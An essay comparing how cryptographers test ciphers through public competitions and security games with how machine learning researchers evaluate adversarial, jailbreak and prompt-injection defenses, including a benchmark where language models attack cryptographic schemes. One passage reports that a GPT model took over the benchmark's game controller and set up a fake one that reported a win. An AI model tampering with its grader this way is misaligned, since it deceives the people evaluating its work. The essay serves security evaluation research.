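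Repairs don't shift the burden of proof either. Schneier tells of an amateur who changed his cipher each time a cryptographer broke it. The cryptographer eventually set out three envelopes, each containing a different attack, and told him to take one and not come back until he had found the other two himself. The amateur never returned. Each of his repairs had dealt with the last attack, but that was no evidence that the cipher would resist the next one.

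### The AES competition

A strong cipher can still fail to earn trust. In 1993 the US government announced SKIPJACK, a secret cipher for a chip that would let officials recover encrypted messages under a court order. To reassure critics, it asked five experts to examine the cipher, and they found no significant risk of a shortcut attack. Smid, who led the AES work at NIST, recalls in *Development of the Advanced Encryption Standard* (2021) that this changed few minds. When the government published SKIPJACK in 1998, cryptographers considered it strong for its 80-bit key. The five experts seem to have been right, but outsiders couldn't check their verdict until then. By then, a researcher at AT&T had also found a security failure in the key recovery system, which the panel's verdict on the cipher didn't cover.

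NIST ran an open competition for the next standard. It had no money to pay outside analysts, so it offered designers the honour of being chosen and analysts topics for papers and dissertations. Smid writes that nobody knew whether these incentives would be enough. Each entry had to include a full specification, source code and an analysis of the cipher against known attacks. NIST also fixed the key lengths at 128, 192 and 256 bits, so analysts knew how much work it would take to try every key, and an attack had to take less. NIST received 21 submissions, but six were incomplete, which left 15 candidates.

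Public review lasted about 21 months, from August 1998 to May 2000, in two rounds. Audience members at the first conference proposed some attacks while the designers were still presenting their ciphers. *Status Report on the First Round* (Nechvatal, Barker and colleagues, 1999) lists major attacks on five candidates, and NIST eliminated all five. One attack on the cipher MAGENTA needed $2^{33}$ known plaintexts, about 137 gigabytes, and $2^{97}$ steps of analysis. Nobody could have run it, but with 14 other candidates in the competition, such a certificational attack was reason enough to drop a cipher, although the five were also among the slowest entries. When NIST asked attendees at the second conference which candidates should go on, MAGENTA received one vote in favour and 84 against.

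NIST did not eliminate a candidate for every attack. Nechvatal and colleagues also describe lesser attacks, such as those on versions with fewer rounds, and say that none was serious enough to eliminate a candidate on its own. They admit that scrutiny was uneven. NIST received no comments on the security of some candidates, while others were reported as broken. NIST did not treat the lack of comments as evidence of strength, and chose its five finalists on their overall merits.

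Comparing the finalists by security margin raised a similar problem. *Report on the Development of the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES)* (Nechvatal, Barker and colleagues, 2001) warns that this penalizes the ciphers that attract the most attention. A simple cipher, or one with a well-studied ancestor, gives analysts a starting point, so they can soon attack more of its rounds. An unusual cipher can keep a large margin because nobody yet knows how to attack it.

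The designers' own attacks helped correct for this. The designers of Rijndael, the cipher that became AES, had published an attack on six rounds that others built on. RC6's designers estimated that as many as 16 of its 20 rounds might be vulnerable, and by the end of the review attacks had reached 15. The only attacks NIST knew of on versions of Twofish with fewer rounds were by its designers, who had also withdrawn one of their attacks after finding that it didn't work.

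Cipher designers can be candid about attacks on their own designs because breaking a weakened version does not break the full cipher. A Twofish designer who breaks six of its 16 rounds has a publishable result and has also shown that the attack leaves a margin of ten rounds. The designer of a machine learning defense has less to gain from a successful attack, because it lowers the robustness reported in the paper's main table.

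### Four competitions and their casualties

NIST has since used the same method for hash functions (SHA-3), ciphers that run on very small devices, and schemes meant to resist quantum computers. Fluri and colleagues collected the candidates from all four processes, leaving out every winner except AES. The table shows how many of the collected candidates dropped out at each stage.

| Process | Out in round 1 | Out in round 2 | Out later |
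|---|---|---|---|
| AES, 1997–2000 | 10 | 4 | none |
| SHA-3, 2008–2012 | 37 | 9 | 4 |
| Lightweight, 2019–2023 | 24 | 22 | 9 |
| Post-quantum, since 2016 | 37 | 15 | 11 |

Including AES, the collection has 183 candidates. Fluri and colleagues count 47 of them, about a quarter, with known practical attacks, even though the designers thought their schemes good enough to become a standard. This is the best available evidence for presuming that a new design is weak. The true share is probably higher, because many candidates left early and few people have studied them since. Language models have recently broken some of these neglected schemes at full strength.

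All 47 except SIKE left in the first or second round. By this count, one of the 24 unsuccessful candidates that got past a second round has a known practical attack, compared with 46 of the other 159. The count leaves out Rainbow, a signature scheme that reached the third round of the post-quantum process. *Breaking Rainbow Takes a Weekend on a Laptop* (Beullens, 2022) describes a practical attack on parameters proposed for NIST's lowest security level. Even with Rainbow included, practical breaks are much rarer among the later candidates. This is partly because NIST dropped candidates that analysts had broken. But the later candidates also attracted more attention, so the small number of practical attacks on them is some evidence of their strength.

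NIST is running a further process, opened in 2022, to add digital signature schemes that rest on different mathematics from those it has already chosen. In December 2025, a NIST official encouraged readers to attack the candidates and look for errors in their specifications and security proofs (Liu, 2025, *reminder about "Additional Digital Signatures for Post-Quantum Cryptography," round 2*). Executive Gov reports that 14 candidates entered the second round in 2024. Nine remained in May 2026 after 18 months of evaluation, according to NIST's *Nine Candidates Advance to the Third Round of the Additional Digital Signatures* (2026).

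The Quantum Insider's *NIST Advances Nine Post-Quantum Signature Algorithms to Third Round* (2026) reports that the third round should last about two years, so a scheme from this process will wait until about 2028 for approval. Its designers may update it in the meantime, and Liu noted that some candidates had already changed significantly during the second round. A revision can remove a known weakness, but it also gives analysts a partly new scheme to examine, and their years of work on the old version are weaker evidence that the new one is secure.

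Once people depend on a cipher, the burden of proof tends to move to its critics. NIST reviewed DES about every five years, and Smid recalls that organizations with many DES products usually supported keeping it unless someone could identify a major weakness. NIST kept DES approved for older systems until 2005, years after brute-force attacks had become affordable. By then, a new cipher with a 56-bit key would have had no chance of approval. This is a good reason to demand evidence before adoption, when a cipher is still easy to reject.

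### Why only a break can be shown

The presumption also has a logical basis, because one successful attack shows that a system is insecure, but no observation can show that it is secure, since an attack may come later. Herley (2016) develops this asymmetry in *Unfalsifiability of security claims* and finds that it causes problems for people who demand security measures as well as for designers.

Let $Y$ be the set of systems that will never suffer a bad outcome, and $X$ the set that meets some requirement, such as having passwords of at least 12 characters. Two claims about $X$ are easy to confuse:

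- Meeting the requirement is sufficient for security, or $X \subseteq Y$. A single successful attack on a system in $X$ refutes this.
- Meeting the requirement is necessary for security, or $Y \subseteq X$. To refute this, someone would have to find a system that is secure without meeting the requirement. Nobody can observe that a system belongs to $Y$, because that depends on the whole future, so no evidence can refute the claim.

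Herley mentions that he had used a password of six lowercase letters at a large online shop for 15 years without incident. This doesn't refute the claim that such passwords are insecure, because someone might still guess his password.

Demands can therefore accumulate without limit, because a new attack is a reason to add a requirement but no possible observation is a reason to drop one. Herley's example is the rule that every account needs its own strong password. Someone with 100 accounts and random 40-bit passwords has to remember 4,525 bits, 4,000 for the passwords and about 525 for which password belongs to which account. This is like memorizing 1,362 digits of π. Each separate password protects an account against a leak at another, but hardly anyone can remember them all if every one is treated as necessary.

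His argument applies to the cryptographers' rule too. "A cipher is insecure unless experts have attacked it for years" states a necessary condition for security, and nothing could refute it. The rule is easier to defend as advice about trust. An unexamined cipher may be secure, but nobody has grounds to believe it is, and a well-examined one is available for free. If no such alternative existed, people might reasonably use the unexamined cipher.

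Cryptographers also need a limit on how much security they demand, since one can always ask for another round or a longer key. In the AES competition, performance set that limit. Serpent's designers used 32 rounds, twice as many as they thought necessary against known attacks, which made it relatively slow. NIST judged that MARS, Serpent and Twofish had high security margins, while those of Rijndael and RC6 were adequate. It chose Rijndael, which was fast on every kind of machine considered.

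Herley's distinction helps sort the demands people make of machine learning defenses. Plenty of evidence supports the demand to test defenses against adaptive attacks, including the results of Nasr and colleagues. If adaptive attacks had done no better than fixed ones across many defenses, researchers could have concluded that adaptive attacks weren't worth the effort.

Assumptions about what attackers can do are harder to test than assumptions about what they can't. A successful attack may show that a designer was wrong to think something was beyond attackers. But if she assumes they can do something, such as obtain the model's weights, she will never learn that she was too cautious. Herley points out that the same holds for formal proofs, which also begin from assumptions about the attacker.

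Excessive caution in defending a machine learning model makes it less accurate. *On Heuristic Models, Assumptions, and Parameters* (Judson and Feigenbaum, 2022) discusses the perturbation budget $\epsilon$ as an example. A larger $\epsilon$ covers a stronger attacker, but a model trained to ignore larger changes also ignores small differences that matter, and it makes more mistakes on ordinary inputs. Choosing $\epsilon$ means deciding how much accuracy to give up for robustness, so a reviewer who asks for a larger budget should have to explain which attacker it is meant to stop.

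### Designers who attack their own defenses

Machine learning researchers have adopted the rule that designers must attack their own defenses. Carlini and colleagues ask designers to change their frame of mind completely once a defense is finished and try as hard as possible to show that it doesn't work. Running existing attacks with their default settings isn't enough, because other people tuned those attacks against older defenses. The designer should ask why the defense might disrupt an existing attack, then build an attack that avoids the problem. Carlini and colleagues call this evaluation the most important part of a defense paper.

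They go on to say that designers must show that every attack that might work fails. Nobody can do that, and taken literally, the demand is the kind Herley warns about. In practice, a reader can instead ask for an exact claim, the attacks tried against it, and enough detail for someone else to try others.

Researchers also expect designers to release their code and trained models, which serves the same purpose as publishing a cipher. Without these, attackers have to rebuild the defense, as Athalye and colleagues did, and could mistakenly build and attack a weaker version. In *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025) credit open releases for the widespread use of white-box tests.

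By 2020 many designers accepted the duty to test their defenses with adaptive attacks and reported the results, but the attacks were often poor. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr and colleagues re-attacked thirteen published defenses, most of which their designers had already tested with adaptive attacks, and got past all of them. Citing this work, Schwinn and colleagues observe that later evaluations often exposed a defense's weaknesses with standard attacks that already existed when the defense was published.

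Schneier's remark about ciphers explains much of this. A designer who overlooked a weakness while building a defense is likely to overlook it again while testing. Schneier also thought cipher designers needed a record of breaking other people's work, but designers of defenses aren't required to have one. They also have a conflict of interest when they test their own defense, because a highly successful attack leaves them without a defense to publish.

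Designers could reduce this conflict by reporting the perturbation budget at which their defense fails. To find it, they can raise the budget until the attack succeeds on every image, as analysts remove rounds from a cipher until they can break it. This also checks the attack. An attacker with an unlimited budget can replace the whole image, so if accuracy stays high even then, the attack is faulty.

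Papers from 2025 and 2026 show some improvement but much the same problem. In 2025, Nasr and colleagues broke a set of language model defenses, and the designers' own tests had missed the weaknesses in most of them. In 2026, the papers on reasoning-enabled task alignment and on BrowseSafe++ reported results for fixed and adaptive attacks side by side, so readers can see how much difference the adaptation made. But in the 2026 test of Progent, the adaptive attack did worse than the standard one. A paper can meet the requirement with an adaptive attack that is too weak to show much about the defense.

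### What machine learning left out

A machine learning defense doesn't have to go through a period of public attack before people trust it. AES candidates faced almost two years of such attack before NIST chose one, while a paper proposing a defense can appear with only its designers' evaluation and the comments of a few reviewers. Other researchers may then build on the reported figure before anyone outside the team has tested the defense. Academic cryptographers also publish new designs quickly, but they don't regard publication as a reason to use them.

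Machine learning also has no permanent group of attackers. The AES conferences drew between 180 and 230 people, many of them there to discuss ways of breaking the candidates. Nasr and colleagues held a competition that was similar in spirit and had more than 500 participants, but it was a single event. Re-evaluations of defenses depend heavily on a small group of researchers. Carlini, for instance, took part in those of 2018, 2020 and 2025. RobustBench gives every image classifier the same minimum test and records better attacks when someone reports them, but it can't make anyone look for those attacks.

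Machine learning also has no procedure for withdrawing a defense after it is broken. In cryptography, NIST can drop a candidate or, much more slowly, withdraw a standard, and the SIKE team tells people not to use its own scheme. Nobody has a role like NIST's for machine learning defenses. Carlini and colleagues want later papers to quote the corrected accuracy, but a reader who finds only the original paper will see the old figure. Schwinn and colleagues write that most defenses of the past decade proved flawed and contributed little measurable progress. A clear record of which defenses had failed, and why, might have saved some of that effort.

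Conferences could close a few of these gaps without an institution like NIST by publishing defenses as candidates, inviting attacks for a year and attaching the results to the original papers. They would still need people willing to attack the defenses.

### Who will attack a language model defense

Outside attackers were already scarce for image classifiers, and Schwinn and colleagues give several reasons to expect even fewer for language models. By February 2025, when they wrote, testing an image defense had become fairly routine because researchers had clear definitions of success and reliable standard attacks. An adaptive test of a language model defense still took considerable human effort. Automated attacks did worse than people and often failed even against undefended models.

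This weakness made failed attacks hard to interpret. For images, an attack with no limit on changes to the image should always succeed, so a failure means the test is faulty. On language models, even unlimited automated attacks could fail, so researchers couldn't use the same check to tell a strong defense from a weak attacker. They also had to decide whether a response was harmful. Many used another language model as the judge, and Schwinn and colleagues cite evidence that such judges were often only slightly better than guessing. If the judge was a company's model, it could also change between studies.

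Incentives also draw researchers away from testing ordinary defenses. Schwinn and colleagues object that researchers emphasize achieving the highest attack success against companies' models over work that others can reproduce and compare. Breaking a famous chatbot probably attracts much more attention than spending weeks on an ordinary paper's defense, which most readers already expect to fail. NIST dealt with a similar shortage by reducing the number of targets and making each one important. Breaking an AES finalist would have changed a world standard, but breaking a typical language model defense has no comparable effect.

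Automated attackers could make up for some of the missing people, and they have improved since early 2025. The automated search that Nasr and colleagues used succeeded in most cases, though people still did better. Automated attackers can also keep going long after a person would stop. The 2026 attacker, which ran for up to 500 rounds, defeated defenses that had held for more than 200 rounds. AutoAdvExBench requires more than a search with a fixed method. A language model has to devise an attack on a published image defense, as Athalye and colleagues did by hand.

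If such systems become good enough, a conference could run one against every submitted defense, and each year run a better one against the defenses it had already published. This would remove much of the effort that Schwinn and colleagues describe. Defenses would also be less likely to go untested because nobody found them interesting, as happened to some of the AES candidates.

But designers would have access to the same automated attackers and would revise each defense until it passed. Every published defense would then have survived the automated attacker, just as every published cipher has survived its designer's own attacks. Passing would be evidence of security only if the attacker was hard to withstand, or if the conference used one that the designers hadn't been able to practise against. Human attackers might also break a defense that had passed, since those in the study by Nasr and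 colleagues together succeeded wherever the automated search had failed.

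## How a claimed break is checked

A claimed attack can be checked quickly if everyone agreed beforehand on what the attacker must achieve and anyone can run the attack to see whether it does so. The attack on SIKE met both conditions, since a doubter could run it on an ordinary computer and compare the key it produced with the real one. Many claimed breaks meet only one condition, and some claims about language models meet neither.

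### The chosen-plaintext game

Cryptographers state what the attacker must achieve as a security game, a contest between an attacker and a challenger who holds the secrets. Fluri and colleagues reproduce a standard example, the chosen-plaintext indistinguishability game. The attacker tries to tell which of two messages the challenger has encrypted:

1. The challenger picks a random key and keeps it secret.
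2. The attacker asks for encryptions of any messages she likes, then hands over two messages of the same length, $m_0$ and $m_1$.
3. The challenger flips a coin to choose a bit $b$, encrypts $m_b$ and returns the ciphertext.
4. The attacker asks for more encryptions if she wants them, and then announces a guess $b'$.
5. She wins if $b' = b$.

An attacker who guesses blindly wins half the time, so cryptographers measure how far she departs from that. They call the difference her advantage:

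$$\mathrm{Adv} = \left|\Pr[b' = b] - \tfrac{1}{2}\right|$$

A scheme is secure in this sense if every efficient attacker has a negligible advantage, meaning one that shrinks faster than any fixed power of $1/n$ as the key length $n$ grows.

The attacker can always win this game if a scheme encrypts the same message the same way every time. In step 4 she asks for an encryption of $m_0$ and compares it with the ciphertext from step 3. If the two match, $b$ is 0, and otherwise it is 1. Her advantage is therefore 1/2, the maximum. She hasn't learned the key, but the weakness is real, because an eavesdropper could tell that today's order to the troops is the same as yesterday's. Applying AES directly to each block has this weakness, even though AES itself is sound. Secure schemes avoid it by mixing a new value into each encryption.

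Other games have other winning conditions, such as recovering the key, forging a signature or finding a collision. In each case the challenger can compute who won, so nobody has to judge whether the attack was impressive.

### Attacks that a program can check

Fluri and colleagues built CryptanalysisBench around such games, with 191 tasks that each use a different cryptographic scheme. The first tier contains 49 schemes with known practical attacks. The second contains 142 schemes. The researchers found no published practical attack on 138 of these, and the known attacks on the other four are too slow for the first tier. They tested the second-tier schemes at full strength and in versions weakened to three degrees. A further challenge set uses well-studied ciphers at the edge of what cryptanalysts can attack, such as seven rounds of AES.

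In each task, a language model gets the scheme's source code and two hours to write an attack program. A separate controller holds the keys and answers only the queries that the game allows. When the model finishes, the researchers run its program again, without the model, against new sessions with fresh secrets, so a program that merely contains the key from an earlier session will fail.

For games that an attacker can win by luck, the program has to win at least 17 of 20 rounds. Blind guessing achieves this with probability

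$$\sum_{i=17}^{20}\binom{20}{i}2^{-20} \approx 0.0013.$$

This rule also rejects some real attacks. A program that wins 60% of the time has an advantage of 0.1, which is far from negligible, but it would pass only about 1.6% of the time. Running more rounds would catch weaker attacks but require more computation.

The researchers tested five models and counted a scheme as broken if a model succeeded in at least one of two attempts. The last three columns give success rates on the second tier.

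| Model | First tier, of 49 | Second tier, any version, of 142 | Most weakened | Least weakened | Full strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 32 | 24 | 14.3% | 8.5% | 4.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 36 | 37 | 22.1% | 7.0% | 5.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 37 | 29 | 17.1% | 7.7% | 6.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 37 | 31 | 19.3% | 8.5% | 7.4% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 42 | 61 | 35.7% | 16.9% | 8.9% |

Three of the eight researchers work at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. This affiliation matters less because people did not grade the attacks by hand. The researchers could not test two newer models, GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5, because of the models' safeguards.

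Mythos 5's failure to break a scheme in this test is weak evidence that the scheme is secure. Given sixteen hours instead of two, the model broke 47 of the 49 schemes in the first tier and 75 in the second. It broke SIKE after 8.9 hours. In most of the new breaks, it had found the weakness within two hours and needed the extra time to build or run the attack.

A successful break also needs interpretation, because the controller checks only that the program wins against the code it was given. Together, the models broke 14 schemes at full strength. Ten of these breaks exploited bugs in the designers' sample code that a correct implementation wouldn't have. Two exploited gaps in a specification, which meant that an implementation could follow the text and still be insecure. Only two revealed a flaw in the design itself.

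One of the two was in SpoC, a scheme from NIST's lightweight competition that encrypts messages and detects tampering. SpoC keeps an internal state, which initially contains the key, and scrambles it with a permutation. The 128-bit version skips the initial scrambling when the message and its accompanying data are both empty. An attacker can make two queries, one with an empty message and one with a single block, and learn the whole state as it is after one application of the permutation. Anyone can compute the permutation backwards, so the attacker can then recover the original state and the key in it. Mythos 5 and Sonnet 5 both found this attack. Earlier public attacks had worked only on versions with fewer steps or had needed large amounts of data against the smaller 64-bit version.

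The other flaw, which only Mythos 5 found, contradicted a published proof. KINDI is a scheme for agreeing on a secret key. Such schemes usually guard against tampering by encrypting the recovered message again and checking that the result matches the ciphertext they received. KINDI's designers left out this check to save time, relying on a lemma that only one ciphertext could lead to any given key. Mythos 5 found that slightly altered ciphertexts can lead to the same key, and it recovered the secret key by observing how the scheme reacted to such changes. Anyone can run the attack program to confirm that the proof is wrong. Fluri and colleagues believe that nobody had reported either flaw before.

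Some models may have recalled published attacks rather than worked them out. This matters for judging the models, but not for deciding whether the schemes are broken. As a control, the researchers used the signature scheme AIMer. An efficient attack on it was published in May 2026, after the training cutoffs of all the tested models. The attacker sees the outputs of a function computed on one secret with different public settings, and an attack is better if it needs fewer settings. The published attack works with 11. Some models succeeded with 25, using a simpler method of their own, but none succeeded with 15 or 11.

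An automatic check is also unreliable if an attacker can tamper with it. In an earlier version of the benchmark, a GPT model took over the game controller and set up a fake one that reported a win, which the verifier accepted. This happened even though the winning condition was formally defined, because the model could access the program that computed it.

Fluri and colleagues acknowledge a more basic limit in their check, which works only for attacks that are practical to run. If a model discovered an attack on seven rounds of AES that took $2^{90}$ steps instead of $2^{99}$, cryptographers would be very interested, but the controller would record a failure. For now, people have to check such attacks, but the researchers suggest that models could instead prove them correct in a formal proof system, where software checks every step.

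### Attacks that people check as arguments

A certificational attack can refute a security claim as completely as a practical attack can. But because it is impractical to run, readers have to judge it from an argument, which can contain mistakes that a demonstration would have exposed.

On 10 April 2024, Chen claimed in *Quantum Algorithms for Lattice Problems* to have found a fast quantum algorithm for learning with errors (LWE). The task is to find a list of secret numbers from many linear equations that they satisfy only up to small random errors. Without the errors, ordinary algebra would solve it. The claimed running time grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, provided that the errors are small enough relative to the other numbers. Combined with earlier results, the algorithm would also have given fast quantum algorithms for finding approximately shortest vectors in lattices,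 which are regular grids of points in many dimensions.

Smart pointed out in *Implications of the Proposed Quantum Attack on LWE* that most of the quantum-resistant algorithms NIST had selected rest on LWE. Aaronson (2024) thought in *That IACR preprint* that the proposed attack would be "an extremely big deal" if correct, although it didn't quite break the main lattice-based systems.

Anyone can easily check a solution to LWE by putting the secret numbers into the equations and seeing whether the errors are small. But no one had a quantum computer that could run the algorithm. Schneier (2024), in *New Lattice Cryptanalytic Technique*, advised being suspicious of any quantum algorithm's claimed speed until someone could code and test it. The claim didn't surprise him, because he thought cryptographers hadn't analyzed lattice schemes enough to be confident in them.

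Readers therefore had to go through the paper step by step. On 18 April Hongxun Wu and Thomas Vidick independently found a bug in the ninth step. Chen didn't know how to fix it and withdrew the claim the same day. The objections needed checking too. On 16 April *A Note on Quantum Algorithms for Lattice Problems* (Shmueli, 2024) had also reported an error in the paper, but Shmueli withdrew the note on 19 April.

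Experts resolved Chen's claim in only eight days, largely because so much depended on it that they read the paper at once. A similar claim about an obscure cipher might go unread for years. The withdrawal doesn't show that LWE is hard, since someone may still repair the ninth step or find a different algorithm.

The dispute over XSL, an attack on AES proposed in 2002, lasted much longer. XSL starts by describing AES as a large system of equations in which unknown bits are multiplied together. Such systems are hard to solve in general, but a trick called linearization treats each product as a new unknown. With three unknown bits $x$, $y$ and $z$, the products $xy$, $xz$ and $yz$ become three more unknowns, and six independent linear equations are enough to find all six.

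A cipher doesn't supply enough equations to solve for every unknown, so XSL makes more by multiplying the existing ones by selected terms. This also creates new products, which XSL treats as additional unknowns. The attack works only if the number of independent equations, meaning those that don't follow from the others, reaches the number of unknowns. Some estimates put an attack on AES at about $2^{87}$ or $2^{100}$ steps, but they depended on assumptions about the equations that nobody could test at full size.

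In 2005, Cid and Leurent's *An Analysis of the XSL Algorithm* presented strong evidence that the method, in its existing form, doesn't solve the AES equations efficiently. For the three years before that, cryptographers couldn't tell whether the attack worked, though it would have been a serious break of the new standard if it did. Nobody could run it, so they couldn't use a failed attempt to narrow down the problem.

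When an attack is too large to run in full, researchers can reduce the uncertainty about whether it works by running part of it, as Wang and colleagues did when they found collisions for a shortened SHA-1. A small test of the XSL attack would have been less reassuring, because the main doubt was whether its count of independent equations would still be correct for a much larger system.

### Checking an attack on a model

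Most attacks on image classifiers are easy to check. Given the original image, the altered one and the model, anyone can measure the largest change to a pixel value, compare it with the perturbation budget, and run the model to see whether the label is wrong. This takes a fraction of a second, however long the attacker spent finding the image. If the defense uses randomness, the checker runs the model many times and counts the errors. Like a recovered key in cryptanalysis, an adversarial example for a classifier is enough to verify the attack.

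Checking a claimed break depends on a winning condition that both sides accept. InstaHide, which came with a challenge but no such condition for the scheme itself, shows how much trouble this can cause. *InstaHide* (Huang et al., 2020) proposed encrypting training images so that hospitals, for example, could train a model together without revealing their patients' scans. The version used for the challenge mixes each private image with another private image and four public ones, using random weights, and then randomly flips the sign of each pixel value. The model trains on the resulting images.

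Huang et al. argued that an attacker would have to solve a difficult computational problem. They conjectured that extracting information could take about $N^{k-2}$ steps, where $N$ is the number of available public images and $k$ is the number mixed together. With 100 million public images and $k=6$, that comes to $10^{32}$ steps, or about $2^{106}$. They also released a public challenge to recover 100 private images, each encoded 50 times.

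*Is Private Learning Possible with Instance Encoding?* (Carlini, Deng and colleagues, 2020) did so. According to DeepLearning.AI's summary, *a privacy threat revealed*, the main weakness is that flipping signs hides little. The attacker still sees how large each value is, and what remains is a weighted sum that she can undo by solving equations. The repeated encoding helps her, because each of the 5,000 encodings contains two private images and every private image appears in about 100 encodings, with different weights each time. She can treat the public images as noise, so she doesn't have to work out which ones the scheme used. The conjectured $2^{106}$ steps were for an approach she didn't need, much as an attacker on the shuffled-pixel defense doesn't need its key.

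Others could check the attack on InstaHide by comparing the recovered images with the originals, and a poster by Carlini, Deng and colleagues described the reconstruction as "(near) perfect". InstaHide's designers, Huang, Song and colleagues, also added the attack to the leaderboard on their *InstaHide Challenge* page, which lists how closely an attack's recovered images resemble the originals and how long the attack took.

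The argument was about what the attack had refuted. In his post *instahide disappointingly wins bell labs prize*, Carlini complained that the InstaHide paper made no refutable claims. He reported that when his team completely broke the challenge, the designers replied that they had never intended the scheme to be bullet-proof. This is his account, and he was hardly neutral, but his complaint has force. A similarity score can rank attacks, but it can't show that a scheme has failed unless someone has specified what score counts as failure. "Encryption" would normally imply a game like the one above, in which an attacker shouldn't be able to tell two encoded images apart, let alone reconstruct them.

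Carlini and his co-authors also tried to supply the missing definition. They proved that no scheme of this type can be useful for learning and also meet a strong definition of privacy based on indistinguishability. Informally, an encoding isn't strongly private if it allows a model to learn two distinct functions. Roughly, an attacker can tell images apart by using whatever the model can learn from the encodings. InstaHide's designers could fairly answer that they shouldn't be held to a standard that nobody can meet, but they would still need to name a weaker one.

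The designers of a later scheme, NeuraCrypt, did give formal definitions of privacy and a public challenge. In *NeuraCrypt is not private*, Carlini, Garg and colleagues (2021) solved the challenge perfectly, starting from an advantage of only 1% and amplifying it in a series of steps. They also showed that the scheme didn't satisfy its designers' own definitions, which left much less room to dispute the break.

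Without a fixed claim, a scheme can be repaired after a break, and the new version has to be attacked and the result checked again. In *A Fusion-Denoising Attack on InstaHide with Data Augmentation*, Luo, Xiao and colleagues (2022) found that randomly varying the images before encoding them easily stopped the 2020 attack. They then broke the repaired version with a new attack.

### When nobody can compute who won

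In *Position*, a paper for the machine learning conference ICML, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that harmful output, the usual goal of a jailbreak, has no formal definition. Early studies searched the model's answer for certain phrases. Later ones mostly asked another language model to judge whether the answer was harmful, but that model has no formal definition to apply either.

Schwinn and colleagues also found that such judges make mistakes, and Rando and colleagues explain how these mistakes distort results. Many judges count any answer that isn't a refusal as a successful attack, even if it is harmless or useless. Attackers can also fool the judge. A defense that resembles the judge will look better than it is. Suppose a model gives 100 harmful answers and the judge recognizes 80 of them. A defense that filters answers with the same judge blocks those 80 and lets 20 through.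 The evaluation then records no successful attacks, because the judge can't recognize the remaining 20.

Human judges don't fully solve the problem. Rando and colleagues note that non-experts struggle to tell whether bomb instructions would work. People also disagree about what counts as an attack, since a user can get harmful text out of a model by asking it to repeat text the user already has. Finally, many companies update their models without announcing it, so an attack that worked in March may fail in April, and nobody outside the company can run the March version to check the original report.

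Some attacks on language models have a clear winning condition. In a prompt injection, the attacker may want an agent to send an email to a particular address, and a program can check whether it did. Rando and colleagues recommend more work on such formal problems when the aim is scientific understanding, but they accept that an informal demonstration is worthwhile when it reveals an immediate danger. They also consider the objection that researchers have just moved from toy problems to real ones, which were always harder to define. That objection may well be right, but researchers would still need a way to check their results.

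*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (Villa, Kohno and colleagues, 2026) defines a security game for AI systems in general. The game uses a predicate $\phi$, which returns true if an answer is acceptable given the prompt and its context, and false otherwise. In a simple version, the developer trains a model, and the attacker inspects it and then chooses a prompt and a context, such as a web page for the model to read. The attacker wins if $\phi$ returns false for the model's answer.

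The full game has settings for what the attacker can do, including whether she can see the model, send it queries or tamper with its training data. If she can tamper with the data, she could win trivially by training the model to say that elephants fly and then asking whether they do. A further predicate, $\psi$, is supposed to exclude such wins.

Models also give bad answers when nobody is attacking them, so Villa and colleagues subtract a baseline. Suppose that, for prompts chosen without access to the model, its answers are acceptable with probability at least $p$. The attacker's advantage is then

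$$\mathrm{Adv} = \Pr[\text{attacker wins}] - (1-p).$$

If $p$ is 0.95 and the attacker gets an unacceptable answer 60% of the time, her advantage is 0.55. A system is secure to within $\varepsilon$ if no efficient attacker has an advantage greater than $\varepsilon$.

This game resembles the chosen-plaintext game, in which the challenger compares two bits to see who won. But Villa and colleagues state that $\phi$ is not implementable, so no program can make the corresponding comparison here. They expect $\phi$ to differ between applications, and users, developers and regulators may disagree about what it should contain. They don't give a general rule for $\psi$ either. The game describes what a break would be, but it can't be used to establish that one has happened until someone specifies both predicates.

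An evaluator could estimate $\phi$ by asking people or another model to judge the answers. The evaluator then has to use the same fallible judge to estimate the baseline $1-p$, whereas the baseline in the chosen-plaintext game is exactly one half, because that is how often blind guessing wins. The measured advantage will be too high if the judge wrongly rejects more answers during an attack, and too low if it fails to reject the attacker's best answers.

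Villa and colleagues also show how to divide the problem between two systems. One proposes an answer, and the other decides whether it meets one part of $\phi$, such as harmlessness. They sketch a proof that if each system is secure for its own part, the combination is secure for both. This could help designers reason about filters, but it assumes that the filter already judges harmlessness securely, which nobody knows how to specify or check.

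Someone can write $\phi$ down if the purpose is narrow enough. A bank could require that its agent never transfer money to an account the customer hasn't approved, and a program could check every transfer against the list of approved accounts. An attacker who got an unapproved transfer through would have broken the system as clearly as if she had recovered a key. But the agent could still give ruinous financial advice without violating the rule.

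## Security levels and the proofs behind them

Evans closed his 2018 keynote with a table that compared cryptography, system security and adversarial machine learning. For each field, it gave the success probability of attacks on the best systems, the usual threat models and the status of proofs. He listed proofs as "required" in cryptography, "common" in system security and "making progress?" in machine learning. In 2019 Carlini reused the probabilities, with credit to Evans, and added the point at which a system counts as broken in each field.

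| Field | Attack success | Broken at |
|---|---|---|
| Cryptography | $2^{-128}$ | $2^{-127}$ |
| System security | $2^{-32}$, about 1 in 4 billion | $2^{-20}$, about 1 in a million |
| Machine learning | $2^{-1}$, or 1 in 2 | $2^0$, or always |

Evans gave two figures for machine learning, $2^0$ and $2^{-1}$. Carlini took the gap between machine learning and cryptography as a reason to doubt that work on adversarial examples was as advanced as cryptography had been in the 1990s. The gap is real, but the table's rows don't all measure the same thing.

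### Probability and work

The cryptographic figure is the chance of guessing a 128-bit key in one try. A figure of $2^{-32}$ would fit a program protected by a random 32-bit value that the attacker has to guess. The machine learning figure is the share of test inputs on which an attack succeeds after running to completion.

Success probability and work are different quantities, but for a good cipher we can calculate one from the other. If the key has 128 bits, an attacker who tries $T$ keys succeeds with probability $T/2^{128}$. Her chance is about $2^{-108}$ after a million keys, and she is certain to succeed only if she tries all $2^{128}$. Carlini's threshold of $2^{-127}$ therefore describes an attack twice as likely to succeed as brute force for the same work. The biclique attack breaks AES by that rule, because it is about 3.5 times as fast as brute force.

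The same calculation doesn't work for an image classifier. Suppose an attack fools a model on 50 of 100 images after 1,000 steps. A million steps may add two or three images, or none, because the other 50 may have no adversarial version within the perturbation budget. A success rate of $2^{-1}$ is therefore not one bit of security, since half the images take almost no work to attack and the rest may be impossible. If any image will do, the attacker can try several. Among ten images picked at random, at least one is vulnerable with probability $1-2^{-10}$, or about 99.9%.

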